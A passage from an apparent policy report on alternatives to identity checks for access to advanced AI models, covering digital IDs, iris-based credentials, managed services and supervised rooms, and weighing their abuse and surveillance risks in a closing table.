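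The analyst in Lagos can't use any of this because she has no EU wallet. Her country would have to issue something similar, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop refusing digital IDs. India has a simpler improvement. Aadhaar holders can give a company a digitally signed copy of their details, including their name. The company can check the copy without contacting the register, so the state doesn't see the application.

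### Scanning eyes

World, the iris-scanning project formerly called Worldcoin, doesn't ask for government documents. Someone whose irises haven't been enrolled before receives a credential on their phone that proves this to websites without revealing their name. *BioBind* (2026) describes a version in which a face check on the phone confirms who is holding it. Porcelli reports that World says it has verified about 18 million people.

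A credential based on an iris scan would give access to refugees and people whose births were never registered. It would also make it harder to open accounts in bulk, though dealers have already sold such credentials cheaply. The credential contains no information about a person's work.

Several governments have stopped World from scanning people's irises. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, after crowds queued to exchange their scans for cryptocurrency worth about $50, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data. Spain and Hong Kong ordered a halt in 2024 over privacy, and Indonesia suspended the project in 2025. Regulators doubted that people who needed the money had freely consented. An AI company that relied on World could not admit new applicants in those countries. People also can't replace their eyes, so a government that seized a register of iris codes could use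 it for decades.

### Letting someone else hold the account

People who can't pass a check can still benefit from a model that somebody else operates. Anthropic already allows approved security firms to offer this as a "managed service". The firm's staff use Claude for a customer, check the result and hand over only the finished work, so the customer never sees the raw answers. The firm explains how the service runs, and a company officer signs off. A payments company in Lagos could buy a security test this way without any of its staff showing a passport, but it would first have to find an approved firm it can afford.

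In October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers learn about flaws in their software without getting access to the models. Private software, such as the payment system the analyst looks after, doesn't qualify. Supporters of differential access suggest a stricter version for the most dangerous models, in which a government or AI company keeps the model to itself and uses it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems.

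A supervised room at a local institution would give users more control. The university or emergency team holds the account, and its staff check that the visitor owns the system under test or has the owner's permission. The visitor works on the institution's machine while a supervisor follows the session, and someone reviews any code before it leaves. Researchers have used confidential US census records in much this way for decades, in secure rooms often at universities, with officials checking results before release. The Census Bureau also runs background checks on these researchers, so a secure room doesn't replace an identity check unless the institution knows its visitors in some other way.

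Supervision is slow. One supervisor handling six sessions a day, 220 days a year, can run 1,320 sessions. In the weak-ID country of the earlier example, nearly 4,000 honest people failed the check, so each would get about one session every three years. Ten supervisors could offer each person about three a year, which is enough to test a server after a major update but would not help a hospital under attack at night.

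Like any sponsor, whoever runs the room can sell places or hand the visitors' book to the police. A visitor can also lie about who owns a server. The exile in San José could use a room at a Costa Rican university, where the Nicaraguan government can't demand the book. A colleague still in Managua doesn't have that option, and would be safer with a foreign sponsor and a connection the government can't read.

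| Substitute | Whom it would newly admit | How people could abuse it | What a hostile state could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| University vouches | Staff with expired or unreadable papers, and a few outsiders | Bribery, insiders, front institutions | Who applied, if it controls the university |
| Local or professional introducers | People without papers who know an introducer | Sold or forced signatures | Who applied, if it can pressure the introducer |
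| National emergency team | Security staff the government already knows | Officials approve their own hackers | Everything in the application |
| UN refugee registration | Refugees without a valid passport | Bribes and false registrations | Where the refugee lives, if someone passes on the data |
| Weaker model without checks | Anyone with a connection | Getting around safeguards, or using skills that remain | Nothing about applicants, since there are none |
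| Credential proving one fact | Few people without official ID | Renting out tokens | Who holds a credential and perhaps who collects tokens, but not where they use them |
| Iris-based proof of uniqueness | People without papers, where scanning is legal | Selling or renting credentials | Nothing directly, unless it seizes the register |
| Finished work or a supervised room | People without ID, phone or card, if an approved host will serve them | Corrupt hosts, false claims to own a system | Who the customers or visitors are, if it controls the host |
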